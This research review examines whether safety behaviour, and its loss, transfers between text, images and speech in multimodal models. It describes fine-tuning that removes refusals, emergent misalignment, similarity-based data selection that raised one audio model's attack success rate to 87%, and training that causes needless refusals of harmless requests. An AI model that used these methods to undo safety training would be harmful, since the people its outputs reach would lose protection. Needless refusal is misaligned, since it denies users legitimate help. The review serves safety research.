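No published study appears to have fine-tuned a vision-language model on harmful text alone and then measured its safety on images. This would require only an open model, such as Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL or Gemma 3, and an existing image benchmark, such as FigStep, MM-SafetyBench or VLGuard. The nearest evidence comes from models that process speech. Training on harmless typed questions weakened one model's refusals of harmful spoken requests, but made another model less likely to give harmful answers to spoken requests.

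### Harmful text training without image tests

Researchers have often done the text-only fine-tuning that the missing experiment requires. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found emergent misalignment in all of them with every dataset. The Gemma models became much less misaligned than the others, so a test on Gemma alone might underestimate the effect in other vision-language models.

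*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes similar training of GPT-4o, which also accepts images. The training data consisted of typed questions with incorrect answers in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more of it than obviously wrong ones. The evaluation questions came from Betley and colleagues' work on text, although the same models could have answered questions about photographs.

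Gulati and Raval had a suitable image test but no model fine-tuned only on text, because every example in their faces dataset included a portrait. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) reviews earlier work on undoing safety training and cites only Gulati and Raval's study for fine-tuning of this kind in VLMs.

The choice of model would also matter because of the floor effect. The vision-language model that Lee and colleagues adapted from Llama-2 in 2024 already had an attack success rate of 96.2% on multimodal safety benchmarks, so harmful text training could have raised it by at most 3.8 percentage points.

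### Benign training on spoken questions

An audio language model has the same basic design as a VLM, but with an encoder for sound instead of images. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, fine-tuned three such models: Audio Flamingo 3 (AF3), Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. They froze the encoders and trained only the backbones, using LoRA, so any change in behaviour must come from the backbone.

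The training data was harmless. The main dataset, SD-QA, pairs 6,083 factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed, with short answers. Native speakers from 11 English accent regions recorded the questions.

Roh and colleagues tested whether training on harmless questions does more damage when the questions resemble harmful requests. They converted each question and harmful request into an embedding, a vector that summarises it, and measured the cosine distance from each question to the nearest harmful request. They then trained models on the closest 25%, 50% or 75% of the questions. For comparison, they used random subsets of the same sizes and subsets of the farthest questions.

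They measured closeness in four ways. The first used each model's own encoder, and the second compared the meanings of written transcripts. The other two used outside speech encoders, one of which captures mainly the voice and recording conditions, and the other both words and sound. With the audio encoders, closeness had little to do with topic. The polio question, for example, was closest to a request about hacking. The transcript method gave matches that were easier to understand, such as a factual question about the 9/11 attackers paired with a harmful request about terrorism.

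To test safety, Roh and colleagues turned the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into synthetic speech and used a classifier to judge whether each answer was harmful. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on these spoken requests, in per cent, before and after training on a quarter of SD-QA, about 1,500 questions.

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest by transcript | Closest by own encoder | Farthest by transcript |
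|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38 | 87.12 | 58.08 | 3.27 |
| AF3 | 7.69 | 13.85 | 20.19 | 14.81 | 3.27 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19 | 9.42 | 30.09 | 5.19 |

Training on the questions with the closest transcripts raised Kimi-Audio's ASR from 4.62% to 87.12%. Training on a random quarter of the questions raised it by less than one point, so in this case almost all the increase depended on which questions the researchers chose. The effect was smaller on SafetyBench, a second set of 939 harmful prompts, where ASR rose from 14.16% to 26.30% with the closest questions and fell to 12.78% with random ones.

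Kimi-Audio also stopped refusing many harmful requests after training on two other harmless datasets, with ASR on AdvBench between 33% and 71%. Qwen2.5-Omni's ASR stayed below 2% after training on the same two datasets, so the drop in refusals that the table shows for it may be specific to training on SD-QA.

Closeness predicted damage less well in other cases. For AF3, choosing questions with the model's own encoder did barely more damage than random choice on AdvBench, and less on SafetyBench at every subset size. When Roh and colleagues trained Kimi-Audio on three-quarters of SD-QA, random selection gave an ASR of 32.69% on AdvBench, while selection by transcript gave 16.92%.

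The largest result was also sensitive to background noise. When Roh and colleagues added café noise to the recordings that had raised Kimi-Audio's ASR to 87.12% and trained the model again, its ASR was 0.96%. With traffic noise it was 18.46%, and in both cases the words and answers were unchanged. Roh and colleagues suggest that the noise may have moved the recordings away from the harmful requests in the model's internal space. But an outcome this sensitive could also vary with the order of the training examples or the random starting values of LoRA, and the published tables give one figure per condition, with no error ranges.

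### The same questions as transcripts

Roh and colleagues then repeated the training with transcripts in place of the recordings, keeping the questions, answers, LoRA settings and number of training steps the same. The VLM studies lack this control. It is also cleaner with speech than with images, because a transcript preserves nearly everything that matters in a factual question.

The control covers AF3 and Qwen2.5-Omni. Kimi-Audio, which had lost the most, has no transcript result because its public training code requires audio. The table compares the two kinds of training on the quarter of SD-QA with the closest transcripts. All the harmful test requests were spoken, and the number of harmful answers out of 520 is in brackets.

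| Model | Before training | After training on transcripts | After training on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF3 | 7.69% (40) | 2.12% (11) | 20.19% (105) |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% (1) | 16.35% (85) | 9.42% (49) |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% (24) | not possible | 87.12% (453) |

Results from Qwen2.5-Omni are the most direct evidence that text-only training can weaken refusals in another modality. The model gave one harmful answer before training and 85 afterwards, although the training data contained no audio or harmful content. Text training weakened its spoken refusals more than audio training did, and Roh and colleagues report the same in most of the conditions they compared.

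AF3 changed in the opposite direction. Training on transcripts reduced its ASR on spoken AdvBench requests at all three subset sizes, while training on recordings of the same questions increased it. The answers were identical in both versions, so the form of the input clearly mattered for AF3. If the loss of refusals came only from learning to give direct answers, both versions should have caused it.

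AF3's ASR may have fallen because the model learned to answer in a few words, such as "1955", making its replies too short for the classifier to count as harmful, rather than because it refused more often. Short training answers do not always lower ASR, however. Kimi-Audio's ASR rose to between 66% and 71% after training on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers. Counting AF3's refusals would show whether it refused more often.

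These results do not give a transfer ratio, because Roh and colleagues tested the models only with spoken requests. How fine-tuning on the transcripts affected refusals of typed requests is unknown. AF3's text safety may have declined without affecting its speech safety, which would suggest some separation between the modalities. Or its text safety may not have declined at all, so there was no damage to transfer. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the 16-point rise on speech could be larger or smaller than the rise on text.

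### Why the two models differed

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model connects sound to its backbone. AF3 has a two-layer projector, which they believe compresses speech into a region far from text. Text training would then leave AF3's handling of speech mostly unchanged, while audio training would change it in a region that safety training never covered. They describe Qwen2.5-Omni as passing the encoder's output straight to the backbone, so that speech and text overlap and training on either can disrupt the same refusals.

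Measurements of Qwen2.5-Omni only partly support this account. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) compared the model's speech and text representations across layers. Speech representations from the early layers were not close to text representations from any layer, and the two became similar only in the middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with overlap at the input, but overlap in the middle layers could have much the same effect if refusal depends on later computation.

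The training settings are another possible cause. AF3 and Qwen2.5-Omni both have a Qwen2.5-7B backbone, but Roh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni with five times AF3's learning rate and half its LoRA rank. They trained Kimi-Audio with ten times AF3's learning rate and for five passes over the data instead of three. These differences could partly explain why one model lost more refusals than another. They cannot explain why transcripts and recordings had opposite effects within AF3, because both runs used the same settings. Training each model at several learning rates would help separate the two causes.

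### Recognising harm without refusing it

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests but had stopped refusing them, which would fit the hypothesis of a shared refusal step. Their evidence that refusal weakened is fairly good for AF3, but their evidence that recognition survived is less direct because they never asked the fine-tuned models to label requests as harmful or harmless.

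To measure refusal inside a model, they looked for a refusal direction at each layer of the backbone. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the activations h at the last token of each spoken AdvBench request. They then subtracted the average for requests that the model had answered harmfully from the average for those it had refused:

r = mean(h, refused) − mean(h, complied).

The researchers scaled r to length 1 and calculated the dot product h·r for each request before and after fine-tuning, using the same r both times. A high value means the activations resemble those that preceded refusals in the original model.

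In both original models, the value rose sharply in layers 20 to 26 of 28 (numbered from 0). At layer 26, AF3's average was about 186. Training on the closest quarter of the recordings reduced it to about 34, with an ASR of 20.19%, and training on three-quarters reduced it to about 8, with an ASR of 32.12%. Training on a quarter of the transcripts left the value close to its original level, which matches AF3's low ASR after text training.

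For Qwen2.5-Omni, the value at layer 26 fell from about 310 to 37 after training on a quarter of the recordings and to 42 after training on the same quarter as transcripts. By these figures, the recordings suppressed the signal slightly more, although Roh and colleagues describe the suppression from text as deeper, in line with the higher ASR. Their description seems to hold for half of the dataset, where text training nearly eliminated the signal.

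The Qwen direction is also poorly supported. The original model complied with only one of the 520 requests, so r is the difference between an average over 519 requests and the activations for a single request. As a result, r may reflect that request's topic or wording as much as refusal. AF3's direction is more reliable because it is based on 480 refusals and 40 harmful answers.

Even in AF3, the direction r may reflect recognition of harm as well as refusal. All 520 requests were harmful, and the 40 that AF3 answered may include some that it failed to recognise as harmful. If so, r would partly separate recognised from unrecognised harm, and a fall along r could mean that the fine-tuned model recognised less harm. Adding harmless requests would help test this. If the fine-tuned model could still distinguish them from harmful requests but no longer refused the harmful ones, recognition would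 have survived.

Roh and colleagues infer that it survived, since the encoders were frozen and the models kept most of their general ability. A frozen encoder guarantees that the backbone receives the same representation of the sound, but not that the backbone still recognizes the request as dangerous. That recognition probably happens in the backbone, so LoRA could change it.

Spoken reasoning questions from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark were used to check general ability. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.4% for Kimi-Audio and from 52.5% to 48.5% for AF3, and rose from 59.5% to 60.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The four tasks offer two answers per question, so guessing would score about 50%. AF3 was near that level even before training, so it had little measurable ability to lose. The Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni results suggest that those models had not simply broken down.

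The best evidence that models can still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning comes from a proposed defence. Roh and colleagues took a badly damaged version of each model and added a typed instruction to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests. With no further training, the attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.58% to 0% for Kimi-Audio, from 24.42% to 0% for AF3 and from 30.09% to 0.58% for Qwen2.5-Omni. To follow this instruction selectively, a model needs some ability to tell which requests are harmful. But the models might have started refusing everything, and the published results do not include harmless requests with the same instruction.

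Roh and colleagues contrast their result with results in text models, where they say fine-tuning overwrites both recognition and refusal. The contrast seems overstated, because Guo and colleagues restored refusals in a damaged text model with ten safety examples, which suggests that recognition can survive in text models too.

### From speech to pictures

The audio experiments show that fine-tuning a backbone on text alone can change how it responds to input from a frozen encoder. Most VLMs have the same arrangement of encoder and backbone, so text-only training could affect their image safety in the same way. Two audio models with the same kind of backbone changed in opposite directions, which is a reason to test each VLM separately.

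The size of the effect does not carry over to harmful fine-tuning, because the training data was benign. Harmful examples directly train a model to answer requests it would have refused, so they might weaken image safety even in a VLM that, like AF3, becomes no less safe after benign text training. Their effect might also be more consistent across models, but no audio experiment tests this.

Spoken requests are also closer to text than most images are. A spoken harmful request contains the same words as a typed one, and the model can recognise the harm once it has worked out those words. The closest visual equivalent is a picture of a written request. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) explains that FigStep's 500 images all contain harmful text and come with the same harmless typed instruction. MM-SafetyBench also uses images to express unsafe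 intentions, partly through pictures of text. If harmful text training raised the attack success rate on these two benchmarks, this might show only that the damage extends to words the model reads in an image. A photograph of a dangerous scene contains no such words, so it would be a separate test.

### Predictions for harmful text training

No experiment has tested the predictions below. The table adds images of written text and harmful combinations to the earlier invented example of a shared refusal step. In that example, training on harmful text cut the model's chance of refusing harm it recognised from 90% to 30%.

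| Where the harm is | Harm recognised | ASR before | ASR after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed request, no image | 95% | 14.5% | 71.5% | – |
| Request written in an image | 85% | 23.5% | 74.5% | 0.89 |
| Harmful scene | 60% | 46% | 82% | 0.63 |
| Combination of harmless text and harmless image | 30% | 73% | 91% | 0.32 |

In all four cases the model loses two-thirds of its original refusals, so the floor effect alone lowers the transfer ratio from 0.89 to 0.32. A model that lost most of its refusals of typed requests but kept nearly all its refusals of harmful scenes would be better evidence of a separate safety mechanism for images.

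**Harm in the text.** If a model no longer refuses harmful text requests, adding an image should not restore its refusals, because the model can still refuse or answer based on the text alone. The most likely exceptions are models that refuse more often when any image is present. If those extra refusals are separate from ordinary text refusal, some might survive text-only training. The attack success rate would then rise less with a blank image attached than without one.

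Harmful text-only fine-tuning should reduce refusals of requests written in an image about as much as refusals of typed requests, if the model processes the words similarly once it has recognized them. The effect on refusals of harmful scenes is harder to predict. If the model refuses scenes less firmly than explicit words, a moderate push towards compliance could remove a larger share of those refusals. But refusals of scenes may also depend on image safety training that text-only examples barely affect.

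Images of text may not always behave most like text. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) used text-only protective training to suppress harmful answers, which reduced the attack success rate on harmful images to 0.4%. When they presented the harmful text as an image, up to 58–69% of the suppressed behaviours returned. Harmful fine-tuning could also affect scenes and images of text differently, and the order may not match the table.

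Requests whose **harm lies in the combination** of image and text should show the smallest rise in ASR, because most VLMs miss much of this harm even before harmful training. The rise may be even smaller than in the table, because a model that does not recognize why a picture makes a question dangerous may give a vague or irrelevant answer, which counts as neither a refusal nor a harmful success. More capable models recognize more of these combinations, so they start with more refusals and can give more harmful answers once fine-tuning removes those refusals.

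Emergent misalignment appears in answers to harmless questions, so it needs a separate prediction. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found that it depends on the task in text models. If it depends on the task as much in VLMs, a model trained on harmful typed advice should give bad advice about a photograph more readily than it describes one in a hostile way. Testing only descriptions could then make the transfer to images look weaker than it is.

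## Safety training and unlearning in a single modality

If text and image requests share a refusal mechanism, teaching a VLM to refuse in one modality should make it safer in the other. Researchers have tested this in both directions and often found some transfer, but the amount varies widely. Two studies used text-only training on the same model and evaluated it on the same image benchmark, yet harmful answers almost disappeared in one study and barely changed in the other.

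### Unlearning harmful answers from text

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, argued that since every input ends up in the language backbone, stopping the backbone from writing harmful answers should protect both modalities. They tested this with unlearning, which trains a model away from particular outputs, on LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They trained only the backbone, using LoRA, to minimise

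L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep.

L_harm is the ordinary training loss on a harmful answer. It has a minus sign, so training makes that answer less likely. L_refuse trains the model to give a stock refusal to the same request. L_keep penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary requests.

The text-only version used typed harmful requests and ordinary typed questions. For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues ran the same unlearning on FigStep, the set of pictures of written requests. They also tried plain refusal training, without the L_harm term, on FigStep and on JailBreakV, a larger and more varied set of attacks that combine images and text.

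The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of answers that Llama Guard classified as unsafe, and the second is the percentage without a stock refusal phrase.

| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces (with images) | JailBreakV test set (with images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 / 48.4 | 75.7 / 91.0 | 37.5 / 66.4 |
| Unlearning, text only | 6.0 / 3.6 | 7.5 / 8.0 | 1.8 / 5.1 |
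| Unlearning, FigStep | 11.1 / 31.6 | 28.5 / 43.8 | 21.0 / 33.4 |
| Refusal training, FigStep | 15.1 / 43.3 | 61.1 / 89.6 | 38.2 / 58.6 |
| Refusal training, JailBreakV | 9.8 / 24.4 | 7.9 / 8.3 | 6.8 / 0.0 |

Text-only unlearning brought every rate below 8%. It cut the number of responses without a refusal phrase by 93% on typed requests and by 91% and 92% on the two image benchmarks. LLaVA-1.6 gave similar results. Accuracy on ordinary questions about photographs stayed at about 68%, so the model was not refusing every request that included an image.

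The drop on Jailbreak in Pieces is the most interesting because its typed prompts can be generic, such as asking how to make the objects in the picture. A model that refuses these prompts may have recognised the objects, or it may have learned to refuse the wording. Asking the same question about pictures of harmless objects would test for the second possibility, which short factual questions about photographs would not reveal.

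Chakraborty and colleagues concluded that multimodal unlearning offered no benefit and took much longer, at 14.7 hours of training against 2.2. But they compared a broad text dataset with 500 pictures in a single format, and they acknowledge that the range of harms in the data matters more than its modality. The JailBreakV row supports this, since even plain refusal training on that more varied multimodal data did about as well on Jailbreak in Pieces as text-only unlearning. They did not try unlearning on JailBreakV, so the experiment cannot show that multimodal data adds nothing.

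### One benchmark, opposite results

Zong and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on text-only safety data, and found almost no benefit on prompts with images. Compliance with typed AdvBench requests under a simple prompt attack fell from 78.3% to 8.9%, but ASR on FigStep fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%. The model still answered 85.1% of harmful typed instructions about harmless pictures, down from 87.5%. The last result is surprising because the harm in those instructions is largely in the typed words.

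Two later studies tested text-only training on the same benchmark. Balaji and colleagues repeated the unlearning method of Chakraborty and colleagues. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* trained several models on 2,000 harmful text requests with safe answers and 1,000 harmless text requests, but attached a plain black image to each.

| Study | Model | Safety data | Ordinary data mixed in | ASR on FigStep |
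|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | typed, no image | 5,000 examples from LLaVA's training data | 90.4% → 87.0% |
| Balaji and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | typed, no image | typed, no image | 85.6% → 0.9% |
| *Rethinking Bottlenecks* | LLaVA-1.5-13B | typed, black image | typed, black image | 50.0% → 3.6% |
| *Rethinking Bottlenecks* | InternVL2.5-8B | typed, black image | typed, black image | 38.8% → 30.6% |

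The ordinary data may explain much of the disagreement between the LLaVA results. Most of LLaVA's training examples include a picture and a helpful answer. In the mixture Zong and colleagues used, a prompt without an image was therefore much more likely to call for a refusal than a prompt with one. A model could learn to decide by whether there is an image instead of by whether the request is harmful. The training data in the other two studies had no such cue. Repeating Zong and colleagues' experiment with text-only ordinary data would test this explanation.

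This explanation is incomplete, because InternVL2.5-8B improved little on FigStep even without the cue. The same training did reduce its ASR on two other image benchmarks, from 15.6% to 2.5% on MM-SafetyBench and from 18.6% to 6.4% on a small version of JailBreakV. The training method could also matter, because unlearning pushes the model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals, whereas Zong and colleagues trained only on refusals.

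In the experiment behind their near-zero result, Balaji and colleagues checked general ability only with typed questions, so a model that had stopped answering all image requests would have scored just as well. The protection was also narrow. The 58–69% recovery rate mentioned earlier comes from testing the same unlearned models on 90 new pictures of harmful text in 11 styles, including role-play, foreign languages and encoded text. That rate counts every answer without a refusal phrase, whereas Llama Guard judged only 16.3% to 39.4% of the answers unsafe.

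Balaji and colleagues do not report how the models answered these pictures before unlearning, so it is unclear how much behaviour was already suppressed. FigStep also consists of pictures of text, so the contrast is between one style of written request and many others. Neither test measures safety on harmful scenes.

### When the typed words are harmless

Text-only training helps much less when the danger is clear only from the picture. MSSBench pairs the same harmless question with pictures that make it either safe or unsafe to answer. With the text-only training in *Rethinking Bottlenecks*, the share of unsafe situations that models handled correctly went from 3.0% to 1.0% for InternVL2.5-8B and from 2.7% to 3.3% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. MiMo-VL-7B-RL, a newer model that reasons before answering, went from 19.7% to 16.7%.

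MIS, another benchmark in the same paper, gives the model two pictures and a neutral question that links them in a dangerous way. Text-only training cut Qwen2-VL-7B's ASR from 90.0% to 36.8% on the easier part of the benchmark, and from 89.4% to 42.4% on the harder part, where neither picture shows anything harmful. Nearly all of this reduction came from blunt refusals. On the easier part, these rose from 0.2% to 57.0% of answers, while safe answers that identified the danger fell from 9.7% to 6.1%.

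The same kind of training can make models bluntly refuse harmless requests. It raised InternVL2.5-8B's rate of needless refusals from 5.7% to 26.7% on MOSSBench, a set of 300 harmless image requests designed to trigger excessive caution. Much of the apparent transfer from text to images may therefore be a general increase in caution.

A better-matched comparison from the same team suggests that another factor is involved. They trained InternVL2.5-8B on about 4,000 dangerous requests with answers that reasoned about the risk before responding safely. In the main version, each request referred to objects shown in two pictures, while the other version used the original text-only question, which named the objects.

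| InternVL2.5-8B | ASR on MIS, easier part | MSSBench, unsafe situations handled correctly | MSSBench, safe situations handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.1% | 3.0% | 99.7% |
| Trained on text alone | 34.0% | 14.7% | 99.0% |
| Trained with pictures | 0.2% | 40.0% | 87.7% |

Training on text alone removed more than half of the harmful answers on MIS. On MSSBench, it raised correct handling of unsafe situations by almost 12 points with hardly any loss in the safe ones, whereas a general increase in caution would have affected both. Training with images worked far better, but the small text-only gain on MSSBench still complicates the shared-refusal-step hypothesis, which predicts that text training cannot teach a model to recognise harm it misses in images. Examples of reasoning about risk may teach the model something it can apply to a scene once it has identified the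 objects.

### Training on VLGuard and testing on text

The most widely used training set for transfer from images to text is VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues built. It contains 2,000 images, of which 977 are harmful. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and an answer that explains the problem. Each harmless image comes with a safe instruction that the model should answer and an unsafe one that it should refuse.

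Visual instruction tuning made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse fewer text-only prompts than its backbone, Vicuna-7B. Further training on VLGuard made it refuse more than Vicuna-7B did. The following figures are the percentages of text-only prompts that each model answered without refusing.

| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with prompt attack | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
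| LLaVA-7B | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-7B + VLGuard + 5,000 ordinary examples | 0.0 | 13.1 | 6.0 | 80.8 |
| LLaVA-7B + VLGuard alone | – | – | 0.0 | 41.6 |

The model trained on both VLGuard and ordinary examples refused more unsafe questions than Vicuna-7B and answered more of the safe ones, so it had become better at telling them apart. The model trained on VLGuard alone refused every unsafe question, but also 58% of the safe ones. Both useful and needless refusals had carried over to text.

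These results don't show that harmful pictures teach a model to refuse harmful text. In about a third of VLGuard's examples, the picture is harmless and the typed instruction is dangerous. The model could have learned to refuse harmful text from those examples alone. Training on the same instructions without pictures would show how much the pictures contributed, but Zong and colleagues did not run that control.

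The same problem affects the training with pairs of pictures in *Rethinking Bottlenecks*. The training reduced the attack success rate against InternVL2.5-8B from 21.3% to 8.1% on typed AdvBench requests with adversarial suffixes, but the paper deliberately used training examples in which the typed instruction was already dangerous.

### More needless refusals with a picture

Training on VLGuard has stronger side effects when an image is present. *Rethinking Bottlenecks* tested two VLGuard-trained models on harmless MSSBench questions in three formats.

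| Refusals of harmless questions | Related image | White image | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B + VLGuard | 32.6% | 42.2% | 17.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B + VLGuard | 42.5% | 48.7% | 38.0% |

Both models refused more often with a blank white image than with a relevant picture. *Rethinking Bottlenecks* attributes this to VLGuard's answers to unsafe requests, most of which begin with "I'm sorry", and concludes that the training makes models overcautious about visual input. That conclusion fits Qwen2-VL, but InternVL2.5-8B refused almost as many questions without an image as with one, so most of its extra caution probably wasn't specific to images.

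The paper does not give refusal rates for the white-image and text-only formats before training, which makes the transfer hard to measure. Removing a picture can also raise refusals by itself, as Hu and colleagues found. The change is clear with the related images, however, where both models handled over 99% of the safe situations correctly before VLGuard training and about 64% afterwards.

The caution was somewhat selective. After training, InternVL2.5-8B handled 60.3% of the unsafe situations correctly and failed on 36.7% of the safe ones. If it had refused without regard to the picture, those two figures should have been much closer. Replacing VLGuard's stock refusals with answers that explained the risk raised accuracy on safe situations from 63.3% to 88.3%, but lowered it on unsafe ones from 60.3% to 35.4%.

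### Unlearning harmful answers from images

Balaji and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether unlearning on attacks with images also protects against text-only prompts. They trained only the backbone, using 1,500 JailBreakV attacks that each included an image. They then chose 12 harmful concepts from the attacks and wrote six text-only prompts about each, ranging from direct requests to academic questions and fictional scenarios. The table gives the percentages before and after unlearning.

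| Model | Image attacks, unsafe | Image attacks, no refusal phrase | Text prompts, unsafe | Text prompts, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.1 → 2.4 | 64.1 → 0.3 | 36.1 → 13.9 | 73.6 → 40.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.9 → 1.2 | 90.1 → 0.7 | 15.3 → 2.8 | 95.2 → 3.1 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 28.5 → 7.9 | 76.5 → 0.0 | 31.9 → 9.7 | 100.0 → 31.9 |

All three models became safer on text. Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between them to how each model connects images to its backbone. LLaVA uses a simple projector, InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 tokens, and IDEFICS adds layers throughout the backbone that attend to the image. In their view, less protection transfers in LLaVA because its looser connection lets the backbone process text and images more separately.

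The results support this explanation only weakly. If the transfer ratio is calculated from falls in ASR instead of rises, counting refusal phrases gives 0.52 for LLaVA and 1.03 for InstructBLIP, but counting unsafe answers gives nearly equal ratios of 0.46 and 0.49. The sample is also small, with only 72 prompts, and InstructBLIP's unsafe answers fell from 11 to 2.

Balaji and colleagues' next experiment gives another reason for doubt. They trained different parts of each model on the same image data, and one condition, training only the backbone, repeated the set-up above. This time, IDEFICS failed to refuse 4.2% of the text prompts, compared with 31.9% before. The two runs of the same training differed by 28 points, about three-quarters of the 37-point difference between LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

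The experiment confirmed that transfer from images to text requires training the backbone. When Balaji and colleagues trained only the vision encoder or only the connecting layers, the text results for LLaVA and IDEFICS did not change. InstructBLIP's unsafe answers to text rose from 15.3% to 27.8% after they trained only its connecting layers. A request with no image should not use those layers, so the prompts may have passed through them with a placeholder image, or the answers may vary from run to run. Training the backbone and connecting layers together lowered LLaVA's non-refusals on text to 26.4%, but InstructBLIP still failed to refuse 88.5% of the original image attacks.

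Balaji and colleagues also developed a method called CrossInf to strengthen transfer. It uses a small set of examples from the other modality to estimate which parts of the backbone link the two modalities, then applies unlearning only to those parts. Unsafe answers to the text prompts fell to 1.4% for LLaVA and 0% for the other two models. But the share of LLaVA's answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, to 43.1%, and the published examples show it repeatedly restating the question or saying that it doesn't know. LLaVA may be harmless on these prompts partly because it no longer gives coherent answers.

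The true rates of unsafe answers after unlearning could also be well above the zeros measured with Llama Guard. Three people labelled a sample of answers from across the experiments, and Llama Guard had missed 74% of the answers after unlearning that they considered unsafe. Their labels still confirmed that unlearning had reduced harm, by about 36 percentage points.

### Which direction transfers better?

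Balaji and colleagues conclude that protection transfers better from text to images than from images to text. Chakraborty and colleagues' results on LLaVA support this. Text-only unlearning cut non-refusals on image attacks by over 90%, while refusal training on JailBreakV cut non-refusals on typed requests by about half. Zong and colleagues found the reverse. VLGuard greatly improved LLaVA's refusals of text requests, but text-only safety data did little to improve safety on images.

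None of these comparisons isolates the effect of transfer direction. Balaji and colleagues tested transfer to images on FigStep, which uses one format and one typed instruction. They tested transfer to text with prompts of varying subtlety, some of which have legitimate answers. A model could learn to refuse FigStep's repeated format more easily than those varied prompts. The training data also differed, as did the ordinary examples meant to preserve helpfulness.

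The training data also contains less image-only harm than its labels suggest. JailBreakV includes jailbreaks written for text models and then combined with images, so some of its harmful content is in the typed prompt, as it is in a third of VLGuard. Some of the apparent transfer from images to text may therefore be the effect of ordinary text training.

### Adding refusals and removing them

Even strong transfer of protection would not show that harmful fine-tuning transfers in the same way. Unlearning makes harmful answers less likely, and those answers are text whatever the input. A backbone that can no longer write instructions for making a weapon will not write them in response to a picture either, even if text and images have entirely separate refusal mechanisms. Plain refusal training is a better test of whether text and images share a refusal mechanism, and its results were less consistent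 than those of unlearning.

Harmful training in one modality could transfer strongly to another even if safety training transfers weakly. Safety training can teach a model to refuse a new set of typed requests based on their wording or format, which doesn't help it refuse requests made through images. Harmful training might weaken a refusal step that both modalities already use, as in the earlier invented example.

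The floor effect matters here too, because LLaVA-1.5 answered most FigStep requests even before protective training. Most models in these studies are adapted VLMs from 2023 and 2024. Newer models that already refuse harmful images would be better for measuring damage.

Researchers could test whether removing refusals transfers from text to images more easily than adding them. They would train two copies of a multimodal model on the same typed harmful requests, one to refuse and the other to give harmful answers. Both copies would also need the same ordinary data, in which the presence of an image doesn't predict whether the model should comply. The researchers would then test both copies on typed requests, pictures of text and harmful scenes, along with harmless versions of each.

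## Where refusal sits inside the model

In ordinary VLMs, refusals of typed requests and refusals of images appear to share part of the same mechanism. When researchers silenced about a hundred neurons located using text alone, most models also refused fewer harmful images. A direction computed from typed requests could also make models refuse unsafe images and videos. These studies did not test harmfully fine-tuned models.

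### Computing a refusal direction

D'Incà and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each layer of the language backbone by subtracting one set of average activations from another, much as Roh and colleagues did for speech. They used only typed text and compared harmful requests that the model refused with ordinary instructions that it accepted, so their direction mixes the model's recognition of harm with its decision to refuse. Roh and colleagues compared harmful requests only with other harmful requests, which comes closer to isolating the decision.

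Suppose a layer had only two activation values, and the averages were (6, 1) for refused requests and (2, 1) for accepted ones. The difference is (4, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new request with activations (5, 3) has a dot product of 5 with this direction, which is closer to the refused average of 6 than to the accepted average of 2.

Real layers have thousands of values, but earlier work on text models found that suppressing this one direction removes refusals. D'Incà and colleagues build on that work.

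### The gap between text and image inputs

Attaching an image to a prompt shifts a model's activations, even when the text stays the same. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) studied this shift in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, using three VLMs built on Vicuna: ShareGPT4V and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. One of their datasets pairs each of 1,110 harmful typed requests with a harmless picture. They plotted the top-layer activations at the last input token along the two directions in which the activations varied most. Requests with an image were clearly separated from requests without one, even when the image was blank.

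LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests as plain text, 61.5% with the original pictures, and 56.9% with a blank image. A blank image was therefore enough to produce over 90% of the increase.

Any image must change the activations somehow, so the separation alone does not show that the shift causes unsafe answers. Liu and colleagues tested this by reversing it. They recorded activations for the request without an image, h_t, and with a meaningless image, h_c. They then added the difference to the activations for the real picture, h_o:

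h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c).

The constant α sets the strength of the correction. Calculating a separate correction for each request reduced the unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2%, while using one correction for the whole dataset reduced it to 5.4%. With the separate corrections, the model's score on a set of open-ended questions about photographs fell only from 79.2 to 77.3, so it could still use the images.

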